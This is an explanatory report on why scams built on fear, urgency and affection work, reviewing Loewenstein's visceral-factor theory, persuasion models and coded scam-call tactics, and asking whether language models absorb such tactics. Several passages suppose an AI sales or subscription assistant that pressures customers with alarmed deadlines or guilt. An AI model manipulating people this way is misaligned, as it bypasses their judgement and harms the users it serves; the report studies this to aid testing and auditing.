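# How Scams Use Fear, Urgency and Affection, and Whether Language Models Learn the Same Tactics

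## Scams, arousal and the question about language models

A scam is a fraud in which the target takes part, responding to the scammer's story by sending money, reading out a security code or opening an account. Many of these stories provoke strong feelings. A caller who poses as a police officer frightens people with the prospect of arrest, and a stranger on a dating site may spend weeks getting someone to fall in love with them. Psychologists and criminologists have long asked why such methods work, and on whom. A further question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned similar methods. They could have, because they learn to write from enormous amounts of human text, which includes descriptions of scammers' methods, and then from feedback on their answers, which might reward something like those methods.

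### Fraud and its three families

Current reviews still use the definition of personal fraud from *Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle, 1995), a telephone survey of 1,246 adults. The definition covers any deliberate attempt to deceive someone with promises of goods, services or other financial benefits that do not exist or that nobody means to provide. This fits a fake investment well, but it fits a threat of arrest less well because the caller promises only that the trouble will go away. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, covers that case by defining government impersonation as posing as an official to "collect or extort money".

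Writers differ on whether "scam" is a narrower term than "fraud". Hanoch, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, use the two words interchangeably. Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, treat scams as a subset of fraud, often carried out through personal contact or technology. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing emotion, because some frauds, such as copying a card number, don't require the victim to feel anything.

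In an impersonation scam, the caller or writer poses as an official, a company or a relative. Some of the costliest begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer-protection agency. The target moves money to "protect" it and often loses their entire savings.

In a romance scam, the scammer builds a relationship with the victim and uses it to ask for money. The FBI groups these scams with frauds in which someone pretends to be a relative, such as the "grandparent" scam, where the caller poses as a grandchild in trouble. Official figures for romance scams therefore include some of these impersonation frauds.

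Investment scams use false information to offer large returns at little risk. Most of the money now goes into fake cryptocurrency schemes. The FBI describes these as long operations, run largely by criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to write the messages. The scammers first contact victims by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, and soon move the conversation to a private messaging service. Victims see invented profits on a fake trading platform and put in more money. When they try to withdraw it, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear.

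An investment scam in which the scammer spends the first weeks building affection is called a romance-baiting scam, or "pig butchering", the scammers' own term. It is both a romance scam and an investment scam, but the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a case can be counted as investment fraud even though the scammer began by winning the victim's affection.

### What people lose

Americans filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and put their losses at $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion the year before, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress. Investment scams accounted for about half of the losses, $7.9 billion, while impersonation scams drew the most reports, over a million, and cost $3.5 billion. The FBI, which counts internet crime of all kinds, recorded $20.9 billion in losses for the same year, including $893 million from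 22,364 complaints that mention AI. The two totals overlap because the FBI passes its data to the FTC's database. Most victims never appear in either. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private organisation that handles consumer complaints). Adjusting for underreporting, the agency estimates that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. In an Associated Press poll reported in Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), three in ten Americans said they had personally lost money or information to a scam.

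The FBI's figures for the three families, with the part that carries an AI label, look like this:

| FBI category | Losses in 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

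This was the first edition to count AI-related losses, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted, and the count is rough. A complaint needs only to mention artificial intelligence to get the label. The count therefore misses victims who never noticed a cloned voice or a machine-written message, and it can include someone who bought into a fake "AI trading" product even if a person typed every message. The FBI compares the $632 million with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if most investment scammers did not use AI, and complaint data cannot separate the two explanations. The breakdown by crime type also adds up to only about $799 million and 13,500 complaints, well short of the headline totals, so the figures for individual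 types may be too low. The label also covers fake video and voice cloning as well as text, so readers can learn very little from it about language models in particular.

Fraud harms victims psychologically as well as financially. Bai and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of people after a fraud and found anxiety, depression, shame and self-blame across countries and types of fraud. The distress was more closely related to emotional manipulation and a sense of betrayal than to the size of the loss. The studies differed too much in design for the reviewers to pool their numbers, so there is no overall estimate of how strong this pattern is.

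### Arousal and valence

Psychologists commonly describe a feeling on two scales. Arousal is how activated a person feels, from calm to agitated, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. The scales are independent, so there are four combinations. Fear and rage are unpleasant and high in arousal. Excitement and infatuation are just as high in arousal, but pleasant. Contentment and relaxation are pleasant and low in arousal, while boredom and sadness are unpleasant and also low in arousal.

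On this map, a threat of arrest and a tip about a coin whose price is soaring are at opposite ends of valence but close together on arousal. This report treats such different scams as one subject because, if agitation itself weakens scrutiny, a scammer can get a similar result with fear or excitement. *Arousal* in this sense covers much of what the economist George Loewenstein called visceral factors, which are states such as fear, craving and pain that change what a person wants at that moment.

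Affection fits the map less neatly. Infatuation is an agitated state, but much of a long romance scam consists of good-morning messages and talk about dinner, which are pleasant and calm. Those weeks may build trust, with arousal rising only when the scammer presents a crisis or a closing opportunity. An account of scams based only on arousal would have trouble explaining the calm weeks.

Urgency raises another difficulty because it is a shortage of time and only sometimes a feeling. A ten-minute deadline may agitate the target, and it also leaves only ten minutes to ring the bank, which would matter even to someone calm. *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* draws on research into Chinese phone fraud that connects panic with repetition, interruption and threatening language. According to the paper, these tactics combine with mounting demands and time pressure to narrow attention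 and leave the target fewer chances to pause or verify. The paper argues that compliance (doing what the scammer asks) builds up over an exchange and is not a single error of judgement.

### When the feeling changes and the belief does not

This report distinguishes three kinds of influence. Persuasion changes what people believe or do by giving them reasons or information they can weigh for themselves. Deception causes people to hold false beliefs that benefit the deceiver. Manipulation changes what people believe or do by bypassing their capacity to weigh reasons, and it can use true statements as well as false ones.

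Most scams use deception and manipulation together, and so it is easy to assume that the false belief does all the work. A small calculation shows why it might not. Suppose a caller demands a sum *c* to call off an arrest. The target thinks there is a probability *p* that the threat is real, and an arrest would feel as bad as losing an amount *L*. A person who simply weighed the two would pay when

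*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a scammer demands $2,000, the target sees a 30 percent chance that the threat is real, and an arrest would feel, in a calm moment, like losing $5,000. The expected harm is $1,500, so the target hangs up. Deception raises *p*, the target's estimate that the threat is real. A convincing badge number might raise it to 50 percent, which brings the expected harm to $2,500, and the target pays. Fear can instead make the arrest seem worse. If panic makes it feel like losing $10,000, the expected harm is $3,000 even at 30 percent, and the target pays while still thinking the call is probably fake. Panic could also keep the target from thinking to check the claim, an option the formula leaves out. Nobody does this arithmetic on the phone, but it shows that compliance can change while the credibility judgement (how true the target thinks the claim is) stays the same.

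Researchers who analyse an AI system's incentives try to identify which behaviours would help the system get what its training or task rewards. If they count only false beliefs as a route to influence, and find no case where the system would gain from a person believing something untrue, they will conclude that it has no incentive to mislead. They will have missed every case in which the system gains because a person acts in a state they would not have chosen to decide in. For example, a sales assistant that runs on a language model might mention in every message, in an increasingly alarmed tone, that a price goes up at midnight. The deadline is real and everything else the assistant says is accurate, but the customer buys something they would have turned down after a night's sleep.

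One decent reply is that feelings work through beliefs. Frightened people may simply come to think the danger more likely, in which case *p* has changed and a careful measure of belief would detect the change. Testing this requires an experiment that records belief and action separately. Another decent reply is that an auditor can check whether a statement is true, whereas the line between a vivid message and a manipulative one is hard to draw, and a good deal of ordinary advertising is close to it. A standard that covers only false statements is narrow, but two auditors would usually apply it in the same way, which is a fair reason to keep it. The standard is still incomplete, and scams are the obvious place to look for what it leaves out, since scammers have spent years finding out what gets people to pay.

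### What it would mean for a model to have absorbed a tactic

A language model learns in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Training slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each wrong guess, and over trillions of pieces the model picks up grammar, facts and the styles of many kinds of writer. The collection includes police warnings that quote scam letters, victims' accounts on forums, crime novels and sales manuals, so a model can learn what a false deadline looks like without anyone setting out to teach it.

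Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may give it examples of good answers to imitate, or they may score its own answers and adjust it to produce more of the kinds that score well. This teaches a chatbot to be polite, follow instructions and refuse requests for scam letters, but it is also a second possible source of the tactics. If the score depends on whether users come back, buy something or press the approval button, and a little pressure on users raises it, training will strengthen that pressure even if no developer intended it. Developers can counter the first source by filtering text or training refusals, but to counter the second they have to change what they reward.

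"Absorbed" can also mean several things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In the weakest sense, the model can recognize that a message contains a false deadline or a borrowed authority. A bank would want this ability in a scam filter, and it carries little risk in itself.

A model may also produce a tactic on request, as when someone asks for a frightening message from a tax office and gets one. The danger here comes from the person asking. The FBI describes scammers who use chat generators to write fake profiles and romance scripts, and to start thousands of investment conversations that look different to each target. *PsyScam* (2025) is a benchmark (a standard test for models) built from scam reports on six public platforms. Its researchers labelled the psychological techniques in the reports, then had models classify the techniques, complete scam texts and write new variants of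 them. The models had considerable trouble with both detection and generation. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are best read as a record of 2025.

The remaining sense is unprompted use of these tactics in pursuit of a goal. For example, an operator tells a model to increase subscription renewals without saying how, and the model invents a deadline or tries to make a customer feel guilty for saying goodbye. Neither of the other abilities shows whether a model will do this. A model can identify every trick in a scam letter and never use one, and a model that refuses to write scam letters might still pressure a hesitant customer if its training rewarded sales. Asking for scam text can't reveal this behavior either, because the person asking has already chosen the tactic. A tester has to give the model a goal, leave the means open, and watch what it does when the other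 person starts to say no.

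## Theories of how strong feeling gets past scrutiny

Theorists disagree about whether strong feeling distorts a scam target's judgement or changes only their behaviour. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) argued in detail that people can keep their judgement and still act against it. The essay is mostly about addiction, pain and sex and mentions con men only briefly, but later writers on scams adopted its central idea.

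### Visceral factors and what they crowd out

Besides fear, craving and pain, Loewenstein's visceral factors include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and other emotions. They feel good or bad in themselves, usually bad, and each makes people want particular things more, as when someone in pain wants a painkiller or someone afraid wants to escape. Tastes also affect what people want, but they change slowly, through experience and reflection. A visceral factor can come and go in minutes without changing a person's tastes.

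The theory's first premise is that a visceral factor someone feels right now has a disproportionate effect on behaviour and crowds out almost every goal except relieving it. People with phobias, for example, typically know that the thing they fear is harmless, but the fear stops them from acting on that knowledge. The second premise is that people give too little weight to visceral factors they will feel later, have felt before, or see in somebody else. The first premise would explain why a frightened person pays a scammer, and the second would explain why that person was sure beforehand that they never would.

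The effect of a feeling also depends on its intensity. A slightly sleepy person sensibly goes to bed early. At moderate levels, people struggle with themselves, for example by putting the alarm clock across the room. At the extreme, they stop deciding at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. Very strong fear can make people freeze, which would not help a scammer who needs the target to drive to a bank.

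As a visceral factor grows stronger, Loewenstein argues, it narrows attention in three ways:

- **To the good that goes with the feeling.** Cocaine users report that during a binge they lose interest in food, sleep, money and the people they love. For a frightened person, the good is safety, or simply an end to the fear.
- **To the present.** This applies only to the good in question. A hungry person will make short-sighted choices about food, but will choose between money today and money next month much as anyone else would.
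- **To the self.** People who are hungry, angry or in pain tend to become selfish. Loewenstein had heard from a friend about a transatlantic flight on which the plane suddenly dived, only about half the oxygen masks dropped, and passengers fought over them.

Loewenstein's claim that strong feeling narrows attention to the self fits fraud badly. In a "grandparent" scam the target pays to rescue someone else, and Loewenstein lists pity among the emotions that con men arouse. The grandparent may be paying to relieve their own distress, but if that counts as selfish, so does almost any generous act, and the claim then predicts very little.

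### The value function and five propositions

Loewenstein writes the value of an option as

*v*(*x*, *a*, *t*).

Here *x* is the amount of some good, *a* is the strength of the visceral factor that goes with it, and *t* is the delay before the person gets it. The value, *v*, rises with *x* and falls with *t*. The effect of *a* depends on whether the person gets the good. Hunger, for example, makes eating dinner better and going without it worse. A second function, *v*d, gives the value that people regard as being in their own interest. The gap between *v* and *v*d shows how far a feeling has moved behaviour away from a person's considered view of their interest.

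He then states seven propositions, a word he chose to mark them as tentative. Five of them bear on scams.

Proposition 1 is that this gap widens as the immediate feeling gets stronger. If a person would rank two situations as equal on reflection, their behaviour favours the one with the stronger feeling. Formally, if *v*d(*x*′, *a*′, 0) = *v*d(*x*, *a*, 0) and the feeling *a*′ is stronger than *a*, then *v*(*x*′, *a*′, 0) > *v*(*x*, *a*, 0).

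Proposition 2 is that the gap nearly disappears when the feeling lies in the future. Loewenstein's example is a study by Christensen-Szalanski (1984), who asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority wanted to avoid it, but most of them changed their minds once labour began, and none did so before. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so experience had not taught them much about how the pain would affect their choice.

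Proposition 3 compares acting now with waiting. Suppose someone is indifferent between a smaller amount now and a larger amount later, so that *v*(*x*, *a*, 0) = *v*(*x*′, *a*, *t*). If the feeling rises to *a*′ at both times, they will prefer the smaller amount now, so that *v*(*x*, *a*′, 0) > *v*(*x*′, *a*′, *t*). A frightened target could get real reassurance tomorrow by visiting a police station, or some relief now by paying, and fear makes them more likely to pay. This proposition is the easiest to test, because an experimenter does not need to find out what people think is good for them.

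Loewenstein's theory differs from the usual economic explanation of impulsiveness, in which any reward becomes more tempting once it is available immediately. He expects a short delay to cause impulsive behaviour only when it stirs up a feeling. On his account, a ten-minute deadline should do little to make someone want an offer they feel nothing about.

Proposition 5 is that people underestimate how visceral factors will affect their own future behaviour. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, most participants gave what they thought were powerful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. When other researchers described these results to a new group, most of its members still thought they would have refused. People who read a fraud warning while calm may be similarly overconfident about resisting a scam.

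Proposition 6 is that people gradually forget how strongly a feeling influenced them, so their past behaviour comes to look baffling. In a survey of pain memories by Stephen Morley, 41 percent of people could not recall the sensation at all, and nobody could feel it again. Loewenstein also cites Irena Scherbakowa, who interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror. Some had betrayed friends after interrogators kept them awake or made them stand for hours. She thought the memory may have haunted them all the more years later because the methods seemed so mild. Forgetting of this kind could help explain the shame and self-blame that Bai and colleagues found among fraud victims, because once the fear has gone, the payment looks stupid even to the person who made it.

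### Why a caller wants the money now

Loewenstein writes that con men are expert at quickly arousing greed, pity and other emotions that can "eclipse deliberation". Like high-pressure salespeople and cult recruiters, they insist on immediate action. He presumes they do this because they know that such emotions subside, though he has no direct evidence of what con men know. But he does cite an experiment by Janis and Feshbach (1953) that shows how briefly fear can work. People heard lectures on dental hygiene that were mildly, moderately or very frightening. Immediately afterwards, the more frightening lectures had made people more vigilant. A week later, the more frightening the lecture had been, the less it affected what people did.

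An example with invented numbers shows how timing could matter. A caller demands $2,000 to cancel a $5,000 penalty. The target thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the penalty is real, so paying would save $1,000 on average, and a calm person would refuse. But this target is frightened, and relief from the fear is worth $1,500 to them at that moment. Paying is then worth $2,500 to them, more than the $2,000 demanded, so they pay. An hour later, they would still put the chance at 20 percent, but relief would be worth only $200. Paying would be worth $1,200, and they would refuse.

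With relief added to the earlier formula, the target pays when

*p* × *L* + *r* > *c*,

where *r* is the value of relief. In the earlier version fear raised *L*. Here *L* stays at $5,000 and the target is buying a second thing, an end to being afraid. With these numbers they pay as long as relief is worth more than $1,000. If its value falls by a constant percentage each minute, from $1,500 to $200 over the hour, it drops below $1,000 after about twelve minutes. A caller who relied on deception alone would have to push the target's estimate above 40 percent.

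Paying a little for relief can be reasonable. Suppose the target, on a calm day, would value an end to such a fright at $300. Proposition 1 then describes the other $1,200.

In the illustration, hanging up or ringing a sister might also bring relief, and the formula doesn't explain why the target chooses to pay instead. The scammer has to make payment look like the only way out, perhaps by forbidding the target to speak to anyone. This takes deception, because the target has to believe that paying will end the threat, even if their belief in the penalty never changes.

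Psychologists usually explain the power of vivid events by saying that they come to mind easily and so seem more likely. Loewenstein suggests that vividness may also work by making people feel more strongly, whether or not they change their estimate of the odds. Sales of earthquake insurance rise after an earthquake, when anxiety is high but the risk is probably, if anything, at a low point. Doctors in general know the dangers of smoking, but those who specialize in parts of the body near the lungs are more inclined to quit, perhaps because they see blackened lungs every day. Loewenstein was reinterpreting other people's findings, and sales figures cannot show whether the buyers also thought another earthquake more likely.

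### Careful thought, shortcuts and the pull of a reward

Other theories explain fraud by impaired thinking in the target. Many start from the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. People who take the model's central route weigh the arguments, while people who take the peripheral route rely on cues, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or important. Which route they take depends on their motivation (whether the message matters to them) and their ability (whether they have the knowledge, time and quiet to think about it).

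Pytel (2018), in *Sold a dream*, describes experiments that show how the ability to scrutinize a message matters. Kiesler and Mathog (1968) had some people copy digits while they listened to an argument. The distracted listeners found a Rhodes scholar more convincing than a high-school dropout, but the speaker's credentials made no difference to undistracted listeners. Sparks and Areni (2008) gave people a 600-word transcript of a speech. Signs of hesitation counted against the speaker when readers had 20 seconds instead of five minutes.

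Rusch (1999) applied the model to internet fraud. He argued that scammers must keep the target away from the central route because what they offer is false. In one of his cases, thousands of Yahoo email users gave their card details to a supposed employee who told them they had won a free modem and needed only to pay for shipping. A careful reader might have remembered never entering a contest. In this model, strong feeling is a distraction, because an excited person has less attention for the details.

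The model does not easily explain fraud, because it implies that people think harder when more is at stake, so someone about to hand over their savings ought to be at their most careful. *Consumer vulnerability to scams, swindles, and fraud* (Langenderfer and Shimp, 2001) proposes that strong feeling changes what motivated people pay attention to. When a message arouses little feeling, they read it closely and are more likely to spot the deceit. When it arouses strong feeling, they concentrate on how to get the money and miss signs of fraud that would be obvious to a bystander, so wanting the prize more makes them more vulnerable.

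Langenderfer and Shimp proposed that self-control, gullibility, susceptibility to other people's influence, and knowledge of scams might affect how vulnerable a person is. They called the theory tentative and left the testing to others.

Later work gives this theory some support. Modic and Lea, in *Scam Compliance and the Psychology of Persuasion*, asked students about 14 kinds of scam, and 249 completed the survey. Self-control, social influence and a need for consistency all helped to predict whether they had ever complied with one. A second sample, asked about the previous three years, gave a similar result, except that deference to authority also helped to predict compliance. But the surveys measured lasting traits and self-reported histories, so they cannot show that a feeling diverted anyone's attention at the time. *Call to Claim your Prize*, a study of mass-marketing scams, found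 that people who attended to the reward and minimised the risk were more susceptible. Langenderfer and Shimp would expect this, although wanting to reply may also lead people to minimise the risk. Pytel tested the elaboration likelihood model directly in four experiments built around a fictional predatory student loan, and the results only partly supported it.

### Whitty's model: victims who did check

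Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, found that the elaboration likelihood model did not fit romance scams well. She interviewed 20 victims of romance scams, 16 of whom had lost money. Many had fallen in love but still asked for evidence, and they received boarding passes, local news and official-looking letterheads. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and thought of the well-known Nigerian email fraud. When she raised it, the scammer added a Nigerian ambassador to the story, which satisfied her.

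Whitty prefers to explain this by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and try to reduce it. Her interviewees noticed the warning signs and then worked to explain them away. A defender of the elaboration likelihood model could reasonably reply that a boarding pass sent by the scammer is just another cue, and that real scrutiny would have meant asking the airline. But these people were certainly thinking hard about the story, which is unusual for the peripheral route.

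In Whitty's own model, the scam is a process that runs from the victim's search for an ideal partner through a long period of grooming to repeated demands for money. The effect of each technique depends on what came before it. A request for money tends to succeed if the grooming has built enough trust; if it fails, the scammer goes back to grooming and tries again later. Text-only contact helps the scammer because people tend to idealise someone they know mainly through messages. Once payments begin, victims may feel they have invested too much to stop. Whitty adds the "near win", a term from gambling research for a loss that comes close to success, such as three lemons and an orange on a slot machine. In a romance scam, for example, the victim pays for a plane ticket, and the scammer then claims to have had an accident on the way to the airport.

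Such accounts may be misleading. If Proposition 6 is right, people who look back on a scam will remember the documents and the reasons better than how strongly they felt, so interviews would make victims look more deliberate than they were.

### Does the belief change, or only the action?

The four accounts make different predictions about what the target believes and what an hour's pause would do. The predictions about the pause follow from the proposed mechanisms, though none of the accounts states them in this form.

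| Account | Belief in the scammer's story | Likely effect of an hour's pause |
|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein | Can stay the same | The feeling fades and the target refuses, still giving the story the same odds |
| Elaboration likelihood model | Rises, because cues take the place of evidence | Helps if the target uses the time to think |
| Langenderfer and Shimp | Stays too high, because the target overlooks warning signs | Helps once attention moves off the reward |
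| Whitty | Stays high, because the target explains doubts away | Does little, and may give more time to explain them away |

Stephen Lea and colleagues, whose work Whitty summarises, found that some victims saw something was wrong with an offer but paid anyway, treating it as a long-odds gamble because the possible prize was so much larger than the outlay. A calm person might do the same, so this finding does not by itself support Loewenstein's theory. If the fee is £20 and the prize £100,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning is worth £100 on average. To support Loewenstein, a study would have to show that willingness to pay rises and falls with the strength of the feeling while the target's estimate of the odds stays the same.

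That means asking the same people about both, which researchers have often not done. Modic and Lea, for example, recorded plausibility, giving information and losing money separately. But they measured plausibility by asking whether other people would respond to such a scheme, so that nobody would have to admit to being taken in. The answers are therefore little evidence of whether the students who lost money had believed the story themselves.

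### Fear and anger pull in different directions

In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fear and anger affect judgment differently, although both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices. Angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices, and their estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. This counts against the theory that agitation by itself weakens scrutiny, which predicts that fear and anger would have similar effects.

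Loewenstein can reply that he never claimed all strong feelings do the same thing. In his account, fear makes people want to withdraw, and anger makes aggressive actions more attractive. A feeling's effect on a scam therefore depends on whether the payment looks safe or risky to the target. Paying a fake fine looks like the cautious choice, so fear should help the scammer. Putting savings into an unknown cryptocurrency looks like a gamble, so fear should protect the target, while excitement should help the scammer. This prediction is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that any kind of arousal helps the scammer.

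A possible compromise is that arousal narrows attention whatever the emotion, while the particular emotion determines what the person attends to. Kircanski and colleagues induced excitement and anger in the laboratory to test whether both make people easier to defraud.

Lerner and Keltner's result raises a second difficulty, because the emotions in their studies changed people's estimates of risk. Suppose fear raised the target's estimate of the risk in the $2,000 example from 20 to 40 percent. The expected saving would then equal the $2,000 demanded, even without counting the value of relief. Much of fear's effect might therefore come from changing what the target believes.

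Some emotions seem to protect people. Across the four studies in *Above the Scam* (2022), people who felt moral elevation, the uplift that comes from seeing someone do great good, were less likely to believe dubious claims or comply with suspicious requests. The researchers traced the effect to lower trust in the persuader. This counts against the idea that any emotion makes people easier to fool, but it does not refute a theory about agitation, because elevation may be a fairly calm feeling.

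### Affection that lasts for months

Romance scams are harder for Loewenstein's theory to explain. Visceral states are supposed to subside, yet the false relationships in Whitty's interviews lasted from a couple of months to three years, and some victims kept sending small sums for years. Loewenstein notes that arousal declines as partners become familiar, so his theory should predict that a scammer's influence will weaken.

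One explanation is that the feeling keeps coming back. Loewenstein notes that almost any cue people associate with a reward, even a time of day, can set off craving again. One of Whitty's interviewees, whom she calls Judy, got an email every morning and chatted online every night. She worried when a message was late, felt relief when it came, and described herself as completely addicted. On this view, a long romance scam produces many short bouts of strong feeling, each of which a message can relieve. But a theory that allows for any number of renewals is hard to contradict. Researchers could test it by checking whether payments come soon after the messages that stir people up, and whether they stop when contact is broken.

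Another answer is that the strong feeling only has to last while the victim pays. A scammer groomed one woman for about a month, then invented a crisis, and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend. Loewenstein's theory can explain a weekend of strong feeling, but not the calm weeks before it. The model of romance-baiting scams in *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) can include those weeks because it links different psychological theories to different stages and gives trust and commitment their own role.

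Some of Whitty's cases point strongly to belief as the explanation. Scammers persuaded several women to travel to Ghana to sign for a supposed fortune, and armed men held them there for a couple of days. The women flew home still believing the story and kept paying until the police told them it was a fraud, which a passing emotional state cannot easily explain. Other victims found it hard to break off the relationship even after learning that it was not genuine. They are much more like the addicts in Loewenstein's essay, who know they are making a mistake and make it anyway. Even these victims may have started to believe again, because some scammers confessed to the fraud and then claimed to have fallen in love while committing it.

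## Letters, recorded calls and scripts: which tactics scammers use

Victims may misremember how strongly they felt during a scam, but researchers can read or hear exactly what scammers said in their letters, calls and training sessions. Several teams have collected such material and counted the tactics in it. If arousal matters as much as Loewenstein thought, threats, prizes and deadlines should be common. They are, but tactics that could work on a calm person are almost as common.

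### Calls that investigators recorded

The largest of these collections comes from undercover work in the United States. When investigators found an older person who kept losing money to telephone scams, they took over the person's phone line, posed as the victim, and recorded the calls. *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (Shadel and Pak, 2007) analysed 128 of these calls, made between 1995 and 2003. Shadel and Pak both worked for AARP, an advocacy organisation for older Americans.

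The researchers transcribed more than 300 tapes, sorted them by type of scam, and kept the seven types with more than ten transcripts each. For five of those types they drew 20 calls at random, and for the other two they used every complete transcript. Their list of tactics came from a review by the social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis. Two coders tested the list on practice transcripts until their results agreed, and they dropped tactics that rarely occurred, which left thirteen. In the main analysis, coders worked alone and took doubtful cases to an outside expert, so there is no measure of how closely two coders would have agreed on the final counts.

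Shadel and Pak found 1,112 instances, or 8.7 per call. A typical call contained about four different tactics, some of them repeated.

The Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) reports very similar figures, with 1,103 instances in 128 calls. It was written for the investor-education foundation of NASD, a body that regulated American brokers. The two studies almost certainly used the same recordings. The seven types of scam match, most of the counts are identical or differ by one, and Shadel and Pak both belonged to the group. Kieffer and Mottola's *Understanding and Combating Investment Fraud* (2016) charts the 2006 counts again, so the three publications amount to one piece of evidence.

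### Tactics that raise feeling and tactics that need none

Some tactics work mainly by arousing strong feelings, with a threat, a prize, a plea for pity, a show of affection or a deadline. Others can work on a calm person, who may be impressed by credentials, reassured that other people have invested, or reluctant to back out of an earlier agreement. Stephen Lea and colleagues made a similar distinction in their 2009 report on the psychology of scams for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, which listed both "visceral triggers" and appeals to trust and authority among the ways scams provoke errors of judgement.

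Shadel and Pak did not divide their thirteen tactics in this way, but their counts make it possible:

| Tactic | What the caller does | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| **Raises feeling** | | **573 (52%)** |
| Phantom fixation | Dangles a prize or profit that the target cannot really have | 249 |
| Scarcity | Makes the offer seem rare, exclusive or about to end | 168 |
| Friendship | Acts as a friend who is on the target's side | 99 |
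| Fear and intimidation | Threatens, badgers or describes a disaster | 42 |
| Dependent role | Plays a helpless person whom the target should rescue | 15 |
| **Needs no strong feeling** | | **539 (48%)** |
| Source credibility | Cites certificates, years in business or well-known partners | 121 |
| Comparison | Sets the price beside a much larger sum | 106 |
| Commitment | Holds the target to an earlier agreement, real or invented | 63 |
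| Social proof | Claims that many other people are taking part | 62 |
| Reciprocity | Offers a gift or favour and expects something back | 56 |
| Landscaping | Sets the agenda, narrows the choices or controls information | 54 |
| Profiling | Asks questions in order to tailor the pitch | 52 |
| Authority | Gives orders as an official | 25 |

The even split depends on some debatable choices. An order from a supposed border officer may well frighten people, and moving authority to the upper group would raise that group's share to 54 percent. But friendship in these calls mostly meant small favours, such as splitting a payment in two or picking out the nicest coin, which are very different from the affection in a romance scam.

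Scarcity is the hardest tactic to classify. Shadel and Pak counted four things as scarcity: a rare product, a select group of winners, a short time limit, and a threat to give the prize to someone else. Only some of these put the target in a hurry. Callers selling travel packages mostly told people they had been specially chosen, and seldom mentioned time. Rarity can also raise a thing's value without agitating anyone. Kieffer and Mottola describe a 1975 experiment in which people found cookies more attractive when the jar held two instead of ten. Without scarcity and friendship, the upper group would make up only 28 percent of the total.

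Some of the calm tactics may also help keep the target frightened or excited. A target in that state could ring a relative for a second opinion, and landscaping often involved preventing this. Callers gave the target a reason to tell nobody, such as a supposed police investigation that had put the target under oath. Carter (2015) studied the contents of 52 envelopes of scam mail and found that the writers also pressed for secrecy, along with urgency, while working to establish legitimacy and credibility.

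### How the mix changes with the scam

The thirteen tactics are spread very unevenly across the seven types of scam. In a recovery scam, the caller offers, for a fee, to get back money that the target lost in an earlier fraud. The last column uses the same division as before.

| Type of scam | Calls | Tactics per call | Most common tactic | Share that raise feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins sold as investments | 20 | 13.9 | Friendship (17%) | 55% |
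| Other investments | 20 | 13.1 | Source credibility (26%) | 37% |
| Sweepstakes | 20 | 9.3 | Phantom fixation (32%) | 56% |
| Travel | 13 | 7.8 | Phantom fixation (33%) | 61% |
| Lottery | 20 | 6.3 | Phantom fixation (31%) | 58% |
| Card and identity protection | 15 | 5.6 | Fear and intimidation (45%) | 50% |
| Recovery | 20 | 3.8 | Phantom fixation (29%) | 55% |

Investment callers relied least on feeling. They talked about partnerships with large technology companies, favourable press coverage and the hundreds of people who already held shares. They also promised enormous profits. An average investment call contained five different tactics, and only three of the tactics that need strong feeling ever appeared in these calls, so the average call must have included at least two that don't. These calls date from around 2000 and may be a poor guide to today's fake trading apps.

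Of the 42 instances of fear, 38 came from callers selling protection against card fraud and identity theft, and none came from investment, lottery or recovery calls. This fits Lerner and Keltner's finding that fear makes people cautious, since buying protection looks more cautious than buying shares from a stranger. Shadel and Pak similarly reason that any mention of losses might put investors off.

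The 38 instances are weaker evidence than they look because they were spread unevenly. The average was 2.5 per call with a standard deviation of 2.7, so some calls were full of threats and others had few or none. The most abusive examples all come from one recording of a company that rang the same victim several times. Similarly, nine of the 20 coin calls used commitment, but those nine came from only four companies. Statistical tests that treat every call as independent will overstate how certain the differences between types are.

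The sample may also understate how common fear was. Collection-agency and foreign-tax scams, which one would expect to involve threats, had too few transcripts to be included. The seven types included neither a romance scam nor a threat of arrest.

The number of tactics per call is harder to interpret than the mix of tactics, because a longer call has room for more. Shadel and Pak did not control for call length and hoped that random selection would even out the differences. But choosing investment calls at random does not correct for length if investment calls are generally longer, and the Consumer Fraud Research Group describes them as lengthy.

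### How often an email combines the two

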